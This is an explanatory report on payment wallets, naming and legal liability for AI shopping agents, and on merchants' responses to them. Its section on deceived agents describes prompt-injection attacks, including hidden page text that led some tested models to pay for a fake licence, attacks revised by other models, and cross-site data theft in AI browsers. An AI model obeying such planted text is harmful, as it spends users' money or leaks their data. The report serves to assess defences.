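Prices can vary with the work involved. An upload might cost a tenth of a cent plus 1 cent per megabyte, so a 5 MB file would cost 5.1 cents. An image generator might charge up to $2, depending on how much computing it used. The final price is known only afterwards, so the agent would presumably have to authorise the full $2 in advance. A wallet with a 50-cent maximum might then block the payment, even if the image would have cost 10 cents.

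In Lohe's most ambitious example, a service charges 99 cents for each customer-support problem it solves and nothing if it fails. This would be much harder to automate than charging per request, because somebody has to decide whether the problem is solved.

The payment goes directly to the seller's wallet in stablecoins, which the seller can spend or exchange for ordinary money in a bank account. Sellers can also require agents to identify themselves with Web Bot Auth. The Monetization Gateway extends an earlier Cloudflare service, Pay Per Crawl, which let site owners charge only AI crawlers, and only for content. Cloudflare is also one of the first sellers. Its AI Gateway, which connects developers' programs to AI models, uses the Monetization Gateway to charge agents.

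Lohe expects agents to buy mostly things that sit "upstream of any checkout", meaning the searches, data and computing they need for their work. An agent looking for a kettle might pay a cent for a list of current prices, then buy the kettle by card. This fits Cloudflare's expectation that developers will use the wallets before ordinary shoppers do.

### Why not use a card?

Card fees are too high for payments this small. stock3's *Why Cloudflare Is Betting on Stablecoins for Agentic Payments* gives Stripe's standard US fee as 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a 3-cent API call, that would be about ten times the price of the call. The research agent's 333 calls would cost $9.99, plus about $100 in card fees.

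According to Lohe, a stablecoin payment can settle in less than a second for a fraction of a cent. The seller also doesn't face chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment after the customer disputes it. The lack of chargebacks is much less attractive to a buyer who has paid for something useless.

The comparison with cards is a little unfair, because a sensible API company wouldn't charge a card for every call. It could sell $10 of credit in advance and pay a single fee of 59 cents, or about 6%. That works well for an agent that uses one API every day. But an agent testing 20 APIs would need 20 accounts and $200 in deposits to spend $3. Stablecoins are most useful when an agent buys a little from many sellers, which is the case Papper has in mind.

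Stablecoin transfer fees can be high relative to very small payments. If a transfer costs a tenth of a cent, the fee is about 3% of the price of a 3-cent call, but 100% of the price of a tenth-of-a-cent call. Cloudflare proposed a way around this in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. The buyer would sign a promise to pay with each request, and the seller could collect many of these payments in one batch. Sellers could use the same method for subscriptions. The total cost also depends on the fee for exchanging ordinary money for stablecoins, which Cloudflare hasn't announced.

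### What a name tells the seller

Papper's example of an agent's name is research.example.cloudflare.pay. Here "example" is the handle of a Cloudflare account, and "research" is one of that account's agents. A seller that sees this name can tell which account the agent belongs to and recognise the account when it returns.

The handle builds on Web Bot Auth. A bot's public key is too long to remember, so Cloudflare wants to attach a readable name to it. Papper compares this to web addresses standing in for numerical IP addresses. Some early reports, including Lagonsin's, call the service cloudflare.id, but Cloudflare calls it cloudflare.pay.

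Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wants the name to show a business who sent an agent. According to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity*, the company argues that older bot-detection tools were built for search crawlers and can't distinguish a real customer's assistant from a fraudster, so businesses have to block everything or risk letting fraudsters in.

A handle doesn't always show who is behind a request. Lagonsin writes that a business could see exactly who authorised a request, but also that users could remain pseudonymous. If a user does, the business can tell only that the same account has come back. A familiar company name in a handle proves little either. One of the squatting complaints that InfoQ reported came from a Hacker News user, merek, who found their company's name and several variants already taken and objected that Cloudflare didn't check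 who owned the matching web domain. Until Cloudflare adds such a check, sellers would be wise not to treat a handle as proof of a company's identity.

Agents don't have to show a name. Papper likens an unnamed agent to a person who uses a VPN, a service that hides where a visitor is connecting from. Such a visitor isn't necessarily untrustworthy but may have to pass extra checks. A company may have good reason to keep its agent unnamed, such as not wanting a data seller to know what it is researching. But each seller can choose to favour named agents or refuse unnamed ones. If most sellers insist on names, agents will have little choice but to show them.

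Names are particularly useful for limiting free trials. Suppose a seller offers 100 free calls to each new customer. One person with 50 unnamed agents could claim 5,000. If the seller instead offers one trial per account, research.example.cloudflare.pay and sales.example.cloudflare.pay would share 100 calls. The person could still open more Cloudflare accounts, each with a free handle, so the limit's effectiveness depends on Cloudflare's ability to prevent that.

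Some developers thought the names mattered more than the payments. InfoQ quotes one who argued that an identity from one company's system is useless on an unrelated website, and that the difficulty has always been getting everyone to agree on a provider. If Cloudflare became that provider, the developer wrote, it would have great power over the internet and the use of AI.

### What works in December 2026

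Cloudflare's wallets haven't visibly progressed since the launch. In late November, the newest post in the payments section of Cloudflare's blog was still the September announcement of the gateway's beta. The parts of the system stood as follows:

| Part | Status | Where |
|---|---|---|
| cloudflare.pay handles | Customers can reserve one for each account | Cloudflare states no limit by country |
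| Account Wallets and Virtual Wallets | Not yet available | "Supported geographies", which Cloudflare hasn't named |
| Monetization Gateway | Closed beta, with wide release planned by early 2027 | Eligible buyers and sellers in the United States |
| x402 in Cloudflare's developer tools | Available to developers who have their own wallet | Cloudflare states no limit by country |

In the beta, buyers pay in USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle, and the payments settle on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, according to Grigera Naón.

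The last row of the table means developers can already do much of this without Cloudflare's wallets. Cloudflare's *Charge for HTTP content* offers sellers a ready-made Worker that requires payment before passing a request to their server. A seller needs a Cloudflare account, a server and a wallet address, and sets a price for each group of pages. With Cloudflare's paid bot detection, the seller can charge crawlers and keep the same pages free for people.

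For buyers, Cloudflare's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can pay automatically when an MCP server returns a 402, or ask a person first. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way for software to offer tools to AI models.

Agents can already pay without Cloudflare's wallets, but the wallets should make it easier to fund an agent from a bank account, limit its spending and give it a name. Developers who already use x402 may find the spending limits most useful, because they would otherwise have to build limits themselves or find another wallet that has them.

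### How much agents spend through x402

x402 payments have been small so far. In August, The Defiant reported 160.6 million of them, worth $41.2 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average. The figures come from Agent Economy, which tracks transfers from 18 known facilitators.

The number of payments is a poor measure of the number of buyers. One research agent that spends its $10 allowance at 3 cents a call adds 333 payments to the total. Agent Economy also warns that its count includes tests, infrastructure traffic and repeated calls to the same service. Trackers that follow fewer facilitators report lower totals. The dollar total is a better measure of demand, but it also includes the tests.

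Growth may also have slowed. The developers of x402 reported more than 100 million payments when they announced version 2, about six months after the protocol launched in May 2025. If Agent Economy counts payments the same way, x402 handled only about 60 million more by August 2026, over a longer period. The counting methods may well differ, and a fall in testing could explain some of the change. Still, the figures don't show the rapid growth one might expect from a protocol backed by so many large companies.

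All this happened before the gateway's beta opened, so it doesn't show whether Cloudflare can bring in more buyers. The technology clearly works for large numbers of small payments, but it is much less clear how many agents have something to buy.

### Other wallets for agents

A week before Cloudflare announced its wallets, the crypto payments company MoonPay introduced PayBox, an AI wallet for nontechnical users of Claude or OpenAI's products. MoonPay also added its payment and wallet tool to the chatbot Grok in August. MoonPay is trying to reach people through the chatbots they already use, while Cloudflare is starting with developers and companies that have a Cloudflare account.

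Robinhood, a US investment app, took a different approach in May and let customers' agents make purchases with its Gold credit card. An agent with a card can in principle buy from any shop that accepts one, and the Visa and Mastercard schemes could help shops recognise the agent. A card therefore works better for buying something like a kettle, but its fees make it a poor way to pay for a 3-cent API call.

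InfoQ sees Cloudflare's main advantage as its ability to offer wallets to buyers and a payment system to the many sites already on its network. But agents with other wallets can buy from those sites too, so Cloudflare will have to win customers with its spending limits, names and fees. It has published details of the limits and names, but not yet of the fees.

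## What limits the harm if an agent is deceived or overspends?

A spending limit caps how much money a deceived agent can lose, but it doesn't make deception less likely. Kitesurf's isolation keeps a page's code away from other pages, but the model still reads all the text on the page, so the text can still deceive it. A buyer who paid by card is much more likely to recover the money than one who paid in stablecoins.

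### Code, words and honest mistakes

A page's scripts may try to read another page's data or attack the browser itself. Isolation is the safeguard against this danger.

A prompt injection attack is in the text that the model reads, so it can work without a flaw in the browser. The defence has to come mostly from the model and the software around it. Martinho and colleagues call prompt injection a top priority but describe no defence against it in Kitesurf.

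An agent can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking it. It may buy a $42 kettle for a user with a $40 limit, or order two kettles instead of one.

Prompt injection can also defeat the barriers between sites. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes tests of several AI browsers in early 2026. The researchers stole data from one site through another in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and found the conditions for the same attack in others, including Chrome with Gemini. They concluded that the separation between sites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They didn't test Kitesurf, whose separate cookie jars and fresh sessions should leave an attacker less to steal. But isolates can't stop a model with two pages open from reading something on one and typing it into the other.

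| Safeguard | Hostile code | Misleading text | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Confines the code to its page | Doesn't affect what the model believes | No help |
| Filter that looks for prompt injection | Not designed for this | Catches some attacks and flags some harmless pages | No help |
| Spending limit | Limits losses from the wallet | Limits losses from the wallet | Limits losses from the wallet |
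| List of approved sellers | Blocks payments to strangers | Blocks strangers, but not a misleading offer from an approved seller | Helps only if the agent picked an unapproved seller |
| Asking the user before paying | Helps if the user sees the real seller and price | Same | Same |

Of the safeguards here, only a payment limit of exactly $40 or asking the user could stop the $42 kettle order. Kitesurf has no Live View, but the agent's software could send the user the seller's name and the total in a chat message and wait for an answer. Asking before every 3-cent API call would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

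### How often do pages mislead agents?

In September 2026, Anthropic published a test of attacks on its model Claude Fable 5.1 in 110 simulated browser environments. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic tried them on the newer model 10 times per environment, and a program checked whether each one had worked.

Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, or 2.64%. All 29 came from 10 environments, so most of the attacks failed every time but a few succeeded repeatedly. In 21 of the 29 cases, a separate safety filter had already switched the session to an older model. A developer who thinks an agent runs on the newest model may therefore be relying on an older one during an attack.

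No attack succeeded in 110 test environments when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which inspect incoming content and block outgoing actions that look dangerous. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If the safeguards failed in 2.7% of such environments, a test of this size would still have about a 5% chance of finding no failures. The safeguards are also part of Anthropic's own products, so a developer who connects a Claude model to Kitesurf probably doesn't get all of them automatically.

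The choice of model makes a large difference. In July, Anthropic ran an earlier version of the test, with 129 environments and no safeguards. Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. But more capable models aren't always safer. In September, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, which is from a cheaper line of models, a lower rate than against Fable 5.1.

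Attackers do much better when they can revise their text. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment with invented private data. The researchers come from two universities and Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. The first attacks were based mostly on text found on real websites. If an attack failed, other AI models studied what the agent had done and rewrote the text, for up to 64 attempts in total.

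| Target model | Original attack succeeded | Succeeded after revision | Succeeded after revision, when the goal was to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The attacks in the last column are probably the closest to causing an unwanted payment, because they make an agent change data or settings in an application rather than just give a wrong answer. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much harder to mislead into doing this. But a wrong answer alone can still lose a shopping agent's user money, for instance if the agent recommends a bad product and the user buys it.

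The 64 attempts make this a harsh test. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know which system they are targeting and risk detection each time they try. This is fair, although an attacker can practise in private on any public model. The models in the table are also no longer the newest. Every test page contained an attack, so neither set of results measures how often an agent would be misled in ordinary browsing.

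### Filters for misleading text

A developer can have a second model check each page before the agent reads it. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector for this and compared it with general-purpose models. Their detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless HTML pages, compared with 14.32% for GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models overall.

Even flagging 1.35% of harmless pages is a nuisance if attacks are rare. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, the small detector would flag about 13 harmless pages for each attack it could catch. An agent comparing kettles could skip flagged pages, but it would sometimes miss the cheapest kettle.

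The small detector's false alarm rate rose to 7.40% on Markdown, the more compact format. Markdown also made some attacks harder to detect, including text meant to change an agent's preferences, which is a particular concern when an agent is shopping.

Chen and colleagues report that their detector costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the leading general models. Fetching the HTML of 1,000 pages with Kitesurf would cost about 2 cents at Browser Run's current hourly rate. Checking the pages could therefore cost far more than loading them, so a cheaper browser matters less if the agent needs this protection.

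A model that can recognise attacks may still follow them. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an attacker's text during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack when Chen and colleagues asked it separately. The agent's software should run this check as its own step and act on the result.

### The most a $10 wallet can lose

Scammers already ask agents for amounts that a wallet with a small balance could cover. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler describes a real website that posed as software documentation. Text hidden from human visitors told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, which was fake. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and tested it on this site in a sandbox with 26 models, four of which paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency address had received real payments, but for larger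 amounts, so they don't show that any agent had fallen for the $3 offer.

Zscaler gave its agent no spending limit. The research agent from the earlier example has a $10 allowance and a maximum payment of 50 cents, so its wallet would block the $3 charge. A scammer who knew about the maximum could ask for six payments of 50 cents instead. A list of approved sellers would block both the single charge and the smaller payments unless the scammer was on it.

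The list is less useful if the misleading text is on an approved seller's page. The seller might exaggerate what its expensive data can do, or an outsider might post instructions for the agent in a review on the site. The wallet would still pay, because both the seller and the price are permitted.

In the worst case, the agent loses the whole $10. Papper argues that an owner can worry less about an agent with $10 than one with $1,000, which is true of a single agent. For a group of agents, the largest possible loss is the number of wallets multiplied by the allowance and by the number of times each wallet gets a new allowance before someone notices. The total loss can't exceed the balance of the Account Wallet.

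| Arrangement | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| One wallet with a single $10 allowance | $10 |
| 50 wallets with $10 each | $500 |
| One wallet that gets $10 a day for 30 days | $300 |
| 50 wallets that each get $10 a day for 30 days | $15,000 |

All 50 agents could fail together. If they run on the same model and read the same page, a trick that works on one may work on the rest. Chen and colleagues successfully attacked all seven models on 284 of their 1,024 tasks (28%), although they tailored the attacks to each model separately.

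A weekly budget has the same effect as automatic refills, although Cloudflare hasn't announced a feature by that name. In Papper's example of $100 a week for each employee, a company with 200 employees could lose $20,000 in a week. A fault that began just before the budgets renewed could use up two weeks' money within minutes. The owner can reduce this risk by keeping little more in the Account Wallet than the agents normally spend.

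Having a person approve extra money helps only if that person sees and checks the seller and the page. A deceived agent may say in good faith that it needs $3 for a licence, so its explanation may just repeat the scammer's story.

All these figures hold only if the wallet enforces its limits correctly, and they cover only the wallet's money. A deceived agent could still reveal a password, send private data to a stranger or place an order with a card saved in a shop's account. For the kettle, the user would need a card with its own spending limit.

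### Getting money back from a card payment

If an agent pays $36 by credit card for a kettle that never arrives, the Fair Credit Billing Act lets a consumer in the United States dispute the charge in writing within 60 days of the first statement that includes it. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the credit card company liable along with the seller, but only for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. The kettle costs too little to qualify, so a UK buyer would have to ask for a chargeback under the card network's rules, which also cover many purchases in the EU.

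If the kettle arrives and works but costs $42, the shop has done nothing wrong, and a dispute would probably fail. Consumers in the EU and the UK can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay return postage. US federal law doesn't give online shoppers a general right like this, so an American buyer would depend on the shop's returns policy.

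The law also limits a cardholder's losses from unauthorised payments to $50 for credit cards in the United States, and usually to £35 in the UK and €50 in the EU, unless the cardholder was dishonest or seriously careless. But it is doubtful that these rules cover an agent's mistake. Under the US credit card rule, a payment is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. In the UK and the EU, this depends mainly on whether the payer consented.

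A user who gives an agent a card and tells it to buy a kettle has authorised at least some purchases. The bank could reasonably argue that the extra $2 is a matter between the user and the agent's developer. The user has a stronger argument if hidden text made the agent buy something entirely different, but there seems to be no settled rule for this.

### Getting money back from a stablecoin payment

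No bank can reverse a stablecoin payment after the blockchain has confirmed it. The seller can refund the buyer, but only by making a new payment. In its *Stablecoin Payments* terms for sellers, Stripe disclaims liability for losses if someone supplies the wrong wallet address for a refund.

Even if a payment can't be reversed, a buyer who pays for data and receives nothing can still sue the seller for breach of contract, or for fraud if the seller lied. But suing over $3 isn't worthwhile, and the buyer may not know who the seller is. The practical remedy for such small payments is to stop buying from that seller, which is another reason to keep the allowance low.

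Consumer law gives less protection for digital content than for physical goods such as a kettle. In the EU and the UK, consumers generally lose the 14-day right to cancel a purchase of digital content if they agree to immediate delivery and acknowledge that this ends the right. Companies don't have this right.

The rules on stolen stablecoins are less settled than those on stolen cards. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting its protections for electronic bank transfers to cover stablecoins, but withdrew the proposal that May. The European Banking Authority treats some stablecoin transfers by wallet companies as payment services, so customers in the EU may have rights against the company if a thief uses their wallet. This is another reason to find out who will hold the money in Cloudflare's wallets.

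### Who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions?

The user usually has to honour a purchase the agent makes. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a shop can't hold it responsible. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognise contracts made by software even if nobody reviewed the deal. A shop that receives a normal order for a $42 kettle can't know about the user's $40 limit, so it would have a strong claim to be paid.

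Companies that provide payment tools for agents also write this into their contracts. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* give an action by a customer's agent the same legal effect as the customer's own. Circle issues USDC, but these terms cover its own agent platform, not Cloudflare's wallets.

Some exceptions might help the user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person undo certain errors made while dealing with a seller's automated system, if the system gave no chance to correct them. It was written for human slips, such as ordering 100 kettles instead of 10, and may not cover a mistake by the buyer's own software. If the seller planted text to deceive the agent, a court is unlikely to let it profit from its own fraud.

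The user could also try to recover the loss from the agent's developer. Their chances depend mainly on the contract, and software companies commonly limit their liability. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but excludes purely financial losses such as overpaying for a kettle. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

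A user who wants to argue that an agent disobeyed will need evidence, so the agent's software should save the original instruction and the price and seller shown at the time of purchase.

### Cloudflare's terms for disputes

Cloudflare doesn't appear to have published any terms for refunds or disputes involving its wallets. In its wallet documentation, Cloudflare reserves the right to reject or reclaim a name for any reason. It provides a form for reporting abuse but doesn't describe a way to recover money.

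Cloudflare accepts USDC for its subscriptions through Stripe, and its documentation rules out chargebacks and disputes for those payments. The wallets may have similar terms, but they could differ, particularly because Cloudflare would be serving the buyer as well as the seller.

Before depositing money, an owner should find out who pays if the wallet itself fails. If an agent with a $10 allowance spent $20 because the wallet approved too many payments at once, the owner would have good reason to ask Cloudflare for the other $10. Cloudflare hasn't yet said whether it would pay.

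## How are merchants and other sites responding to AI agents?

Bots make more than half of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, but AI agents acting for a user probably account for only a small part of them. Among merchants, Amazon and eBay turn away agents they haven't approved, while Etsy, Walmart and Shopify have opened their shops to some AI assistants. No merchant appears to have responded publicly to Kitesurf or Cloudflare's wallets, so the evidence concerns agents in general.

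### How much traffic comes from agents

Stephanie Cohen's figure of 57%, which Roberts reported in August, covers all bots. Matthew Prince announced on 3 June that bots had overtaken people for the first time. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), he had originally expected this at the end of 2027. The Stack, reporting on Cloudflare's second-quarter results, gave a higher share of 60.5%.

Cloudflare's measure counts requests for HTML pages, as VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* explains. It leaves out apps, streaming, gaming and email. Someone watching a film may request one page in two hours, while a crawler can request thousands in that time, so the figure is a poor measure of how much people use the internet.

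AI bots make up a much smaller share, averaging 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025 according to Cloudflare's annual review, which VPN Central cites. That presumably includes crawlers that collect text for training AI models, so agents acting for a user would have had an even smaller share. It has probably risen since, because Prince attributes the early crossover to fast-growing agent traffic. But FutureCIO's *Cloudflare unveils new tools and integrations to help companies adapt* (2026) greatly overstates it in saying that AI agents generate more than half of all web requests, which is the share for all bots.

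The number of requests is also a poor measure of the number of customers. An agent comparing kettles might load 60 pages at 20 shops and buy one kettle. *Building an open Agentic Internet* adds that much of the traffic from well-behaved bots refetches pages that haven't changed. Cloudflare sees billions of these requests.

*Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, describes sessions in which a person browses a shop and then hands the checkout to an agent. Lee and Elmore also found sessions that switched back and forth between person and agent. Their data came from Precursor, a Cloudflare tool that checks throughout a visit for behaviour that doesn't look human, such as unnatural cursor movements. Precursor made 206 million checks across 73,438 domains in one day, but Lee and Elmore don't say how many sessions were mixed. Still, a shop that blocks every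 session with an agent in it could lose customers who have already chosen what to buy.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

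Amazon and Perplexity disputed whether Perplexity's Comet browser needed Amazon's permission, as well as the user's, to enter the user's Amazon account. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that in March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems while the case continued, and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data.

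On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer. Because the assistant is a tool, that person is the user, not Perplexity. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals.

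Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The ruling was a narrow win for Perplexity. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws, and said their ruling doesn't settle who is responsible for an agent in other situations. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon took up that option on 21 September, when it filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

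The ruling may not help an agent that uses Kitesurf. According to McCarthy, the judges relied on the fact that Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers. Kitesurf runs on Cloudflare's computers, and its requests come from Cloudflare's addresses. A court might therefore be more willing to find that a company, not just the user, had accessed the shop.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises a similar problem in comments published with McCarthy's post. He thinks courts will now look closely at what a provider does to help its users, and may hold it responsible if that help goes beyond some point that nobody has yet defined. In 2007, Ticketmaster won a case against a company called RMG. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets and relayed their requests through its own addresses. A remote browser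 looks more like that arrangement than Comet does.

Amazon might also have a claim against users for breaking its terms if the law treats them as the ones accessing its online store. A retailer would probably close a customer's account before suing over a small purchase.

### Blocking agents without going to court

Amazon was still free to block agents after losing the appeal. On 20 September, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had blocked Muse, a new assistant that can make purchases for its users. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, but Meta had refused. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a pop-up warning that an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had agreed to.

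According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage without reading them. Both companies could be right, since Meta's systems can store a password that the AI model never sees. Amazon might still reasonably object to another company holding its customers' passwords.

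Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. However, a restaurant has to cook and pack a delivery order, while Amazon ships the same product whether a person or an agent orders it. The comparison fits customer service better, because buyers may blame the shop for an agent's mistakes.

Amazon also uses its robots.txt file to tell some of OpenAI's bots to stay away. One of them is ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information to answer a user's question, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

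eBay had long banned bots that didn't have its permission. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents*, compares the old user agreement with the version that took effect on 20 February. The new one names "buy-for-me agents", bots that run on large language models, and any process that tries to place orders without human review. Having the user approve each order wouldn't be enough to comply, because eBay still bans all automated access without permission. An agent that only compared prices on eBay would break the rules too.

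According to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, eBay wants to stop uncontrolled bots from undermining its revenue or the buying experience for people. The ban was still in force in August, when *eBay CEO Jamie Iannone's playbook embraces Gen Z and a cautious approach* (Brady, 2026) described Iannone's aim as improving the human experience.

But eBay doesn't reject every agent. It wants to choose which ones to allow and set the conditions. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* assumes that the ban spares ChatGPT, because eBay had tested the Operator agent with OpenAI. Iannone has also said that eBay can "plug into third-party agents", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

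### Admitting agents that identify themselves

Many site owners want to let some agents in. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists planning a trip, ordering food and making a purchase among the tasks they want to allow. Cloudflare tries to make this easier by giving "Verified" status to bots that identify themselves and behave well. An operator can identify its bot with a Web Bot Auth signature, or with older methods such as a published list of IP addresses. According to Cloudflare, the bot must also obey robots.txt, keep its request rate reasonable and not evade site owners' preferences.

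Lee and Elmore explain the reasoning with the example of a doorbell ringing repeatedly late at night, which would worry most people until they saw their best friend on the door camera. Similarly, a shop might accept a burst of requests from an agent with a good record but block the same burst from an unknown one. Cloudflare says it will withdraw Verified status from bots that abuse it.

Since July, Cloudflare has also recorded whether people other than the operator can control each bot, as Browser Run's customers presumably can.

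Shops could use the Visa and Mastercard schemes to admit only registered agents. American Express also planned to build on Web Bot Auth, according to Lohe and Allen.

Amazon gives developers little reason to identify their agents. Perplexity kept Comet's assistant hard to recognise when it knew Amazon would block the assistant. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but it had already asked Meta to keep Muse out of the store, so an agent that identified itself would gain nothing there.

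### Charging agents for access

Publishers have a stronger reason than shops to charge agents. A news site earns money from subscriptions and from ads that people see, and an agent that reads an article for its user may bring in neither. Cohen told Roberts that publishers sell subscriptions because people find many small purchases tiresome. Agents can easily make hundreds of them, so a publisher could sell each article for pennies.

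Cloudflare wants to handle these payments through its Monetization Gateway and wallets. On the company's earnings call, Prince described the wallet as groundwork for charging agents "fractions of a penny" for every request, according to The Stack. He also predicted that non-human traffic could outnumber human activity a thousandfold within five years. The forecast deserves some caution because Cloudflare hopes to charge by the request and would benefit from that growth.

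Cloudflare is also changing how AI companies pay publishers. Until now, payment has depended on how often a crawler collects an article. But as TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) points out, an AI company can collect an article once and use it a thousand times, so Cloudflare is moving to payment for each use.

A kettle shop that charged for access would be taking a bigger risk. If all 20 shops charged 1 cent a page, the agent that loaded 60 pages would spend 60 cents before buying anything. It could skip the shops that charged, and each of them would lose a chance at a $36 sale by trying to earn a few cents. Charging makes more sense for pages that cost a lot to produce, such as detailed product tests.

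### Selling through AI assistants

Some retailers let an AI company's assistant sell their products through an agreed connection, which should avoid most of the difficulties of using a shop's website through a browser. In 2025, Etsy and OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which lets an agent buy things for the user, and on 14 October Walmart announced that customers would be able to shop from it in ChatGPT. Digital Commerce 360 reports both agreements, along with OpenAI's plans to let its Operator agent use eBay and the grocery delivery service Instacart.

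These agreements show that large retailers were interested in the idea, but not that it worked. An analyst later wrote in Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* that Instant Checkout wasn't dead forever but was getting "a makeover". The analyst suggested that, after OpenAI and Amazon's partnership, it might become a button for buying from Amazon. Amazon, which had tried to keep OpenAI's bots away, would then be selling through OpenAI.

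Shopify has gone further than most by adding WebMCP functions to the shops on its platform, although these stop at the checkout page. According to nekuda's *Cloudflare Agents Week Recap*, it has since published official documentation for them. A small merchant on Shopify can therefore support agents without building anything. But Search Engine Journal warns that commerce platforms, network companies and the makers of agents may shape what agents can do on a site, along with its owner.

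### What a shop can gain or lose

Advertising is probably one of Amazon's main reasons for blocking agents. The company earned $68 billion from ads in 2025, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Sellers pay for these ads because people notice sponsored products while they search. An agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle may ignore them, which would give sellers less reason to advertise.

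Amazon also says that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, which draw on a customer's shopping history. Some customers may get worse suggestions as a result. Amazon also loses information about what they looked at before buying, and chances to sell them something else.

If customers get used to starting their shopping in ChatGPT or Muse, Amazon could become just one of many stores that fill their orders. In Modern Retail (2025), the e-commerce analyst Scot Wingo said Amazon wants to be "the front door" of the internet and will fight for that position. Amazon has its own assistant for this purpose, Alexa for Shopping. In May 2026 it put the assistant into its main search bar, where it answers some searches by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

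Amazon is less strict about its own agent, Buy for Me, which lets customers buy from other merchants' websites through the Amazon app. Morton reports that small businesses accused Amazon of using their product data without consent. If they are right, Amazon did something very similar to what it now objects to Meta doing.

A small shop has different interests. It probably sells few ads, and many potential customers have never heard of it. If an agent picks the shop's kettle for its price, the shop gets a sale it might otherwise have missed. But agents that compare every shop could push prices down, and the shop would find it harder to turn a buyer into a regular customer.

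It is still unclear how much AI agents increase sales. Amazon says that product searches with its newer assistant, Alexa+, lead to three times more purchases on the device than searches with the older Alexa. The figure is Amazon's own, and the company does not give the number of purchases, so the increase could be from a very low starting point. Some of the purchases may also have replaced orders customers would have made on Amazon's website. The number of products available through Buy for Me has grown from 65,000 to more than half a million, but this does not measure how many purchases customers make.

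Neither figure covers agents from outside companies, and PYMNTS's research suggests that most shops couldn't provide one.

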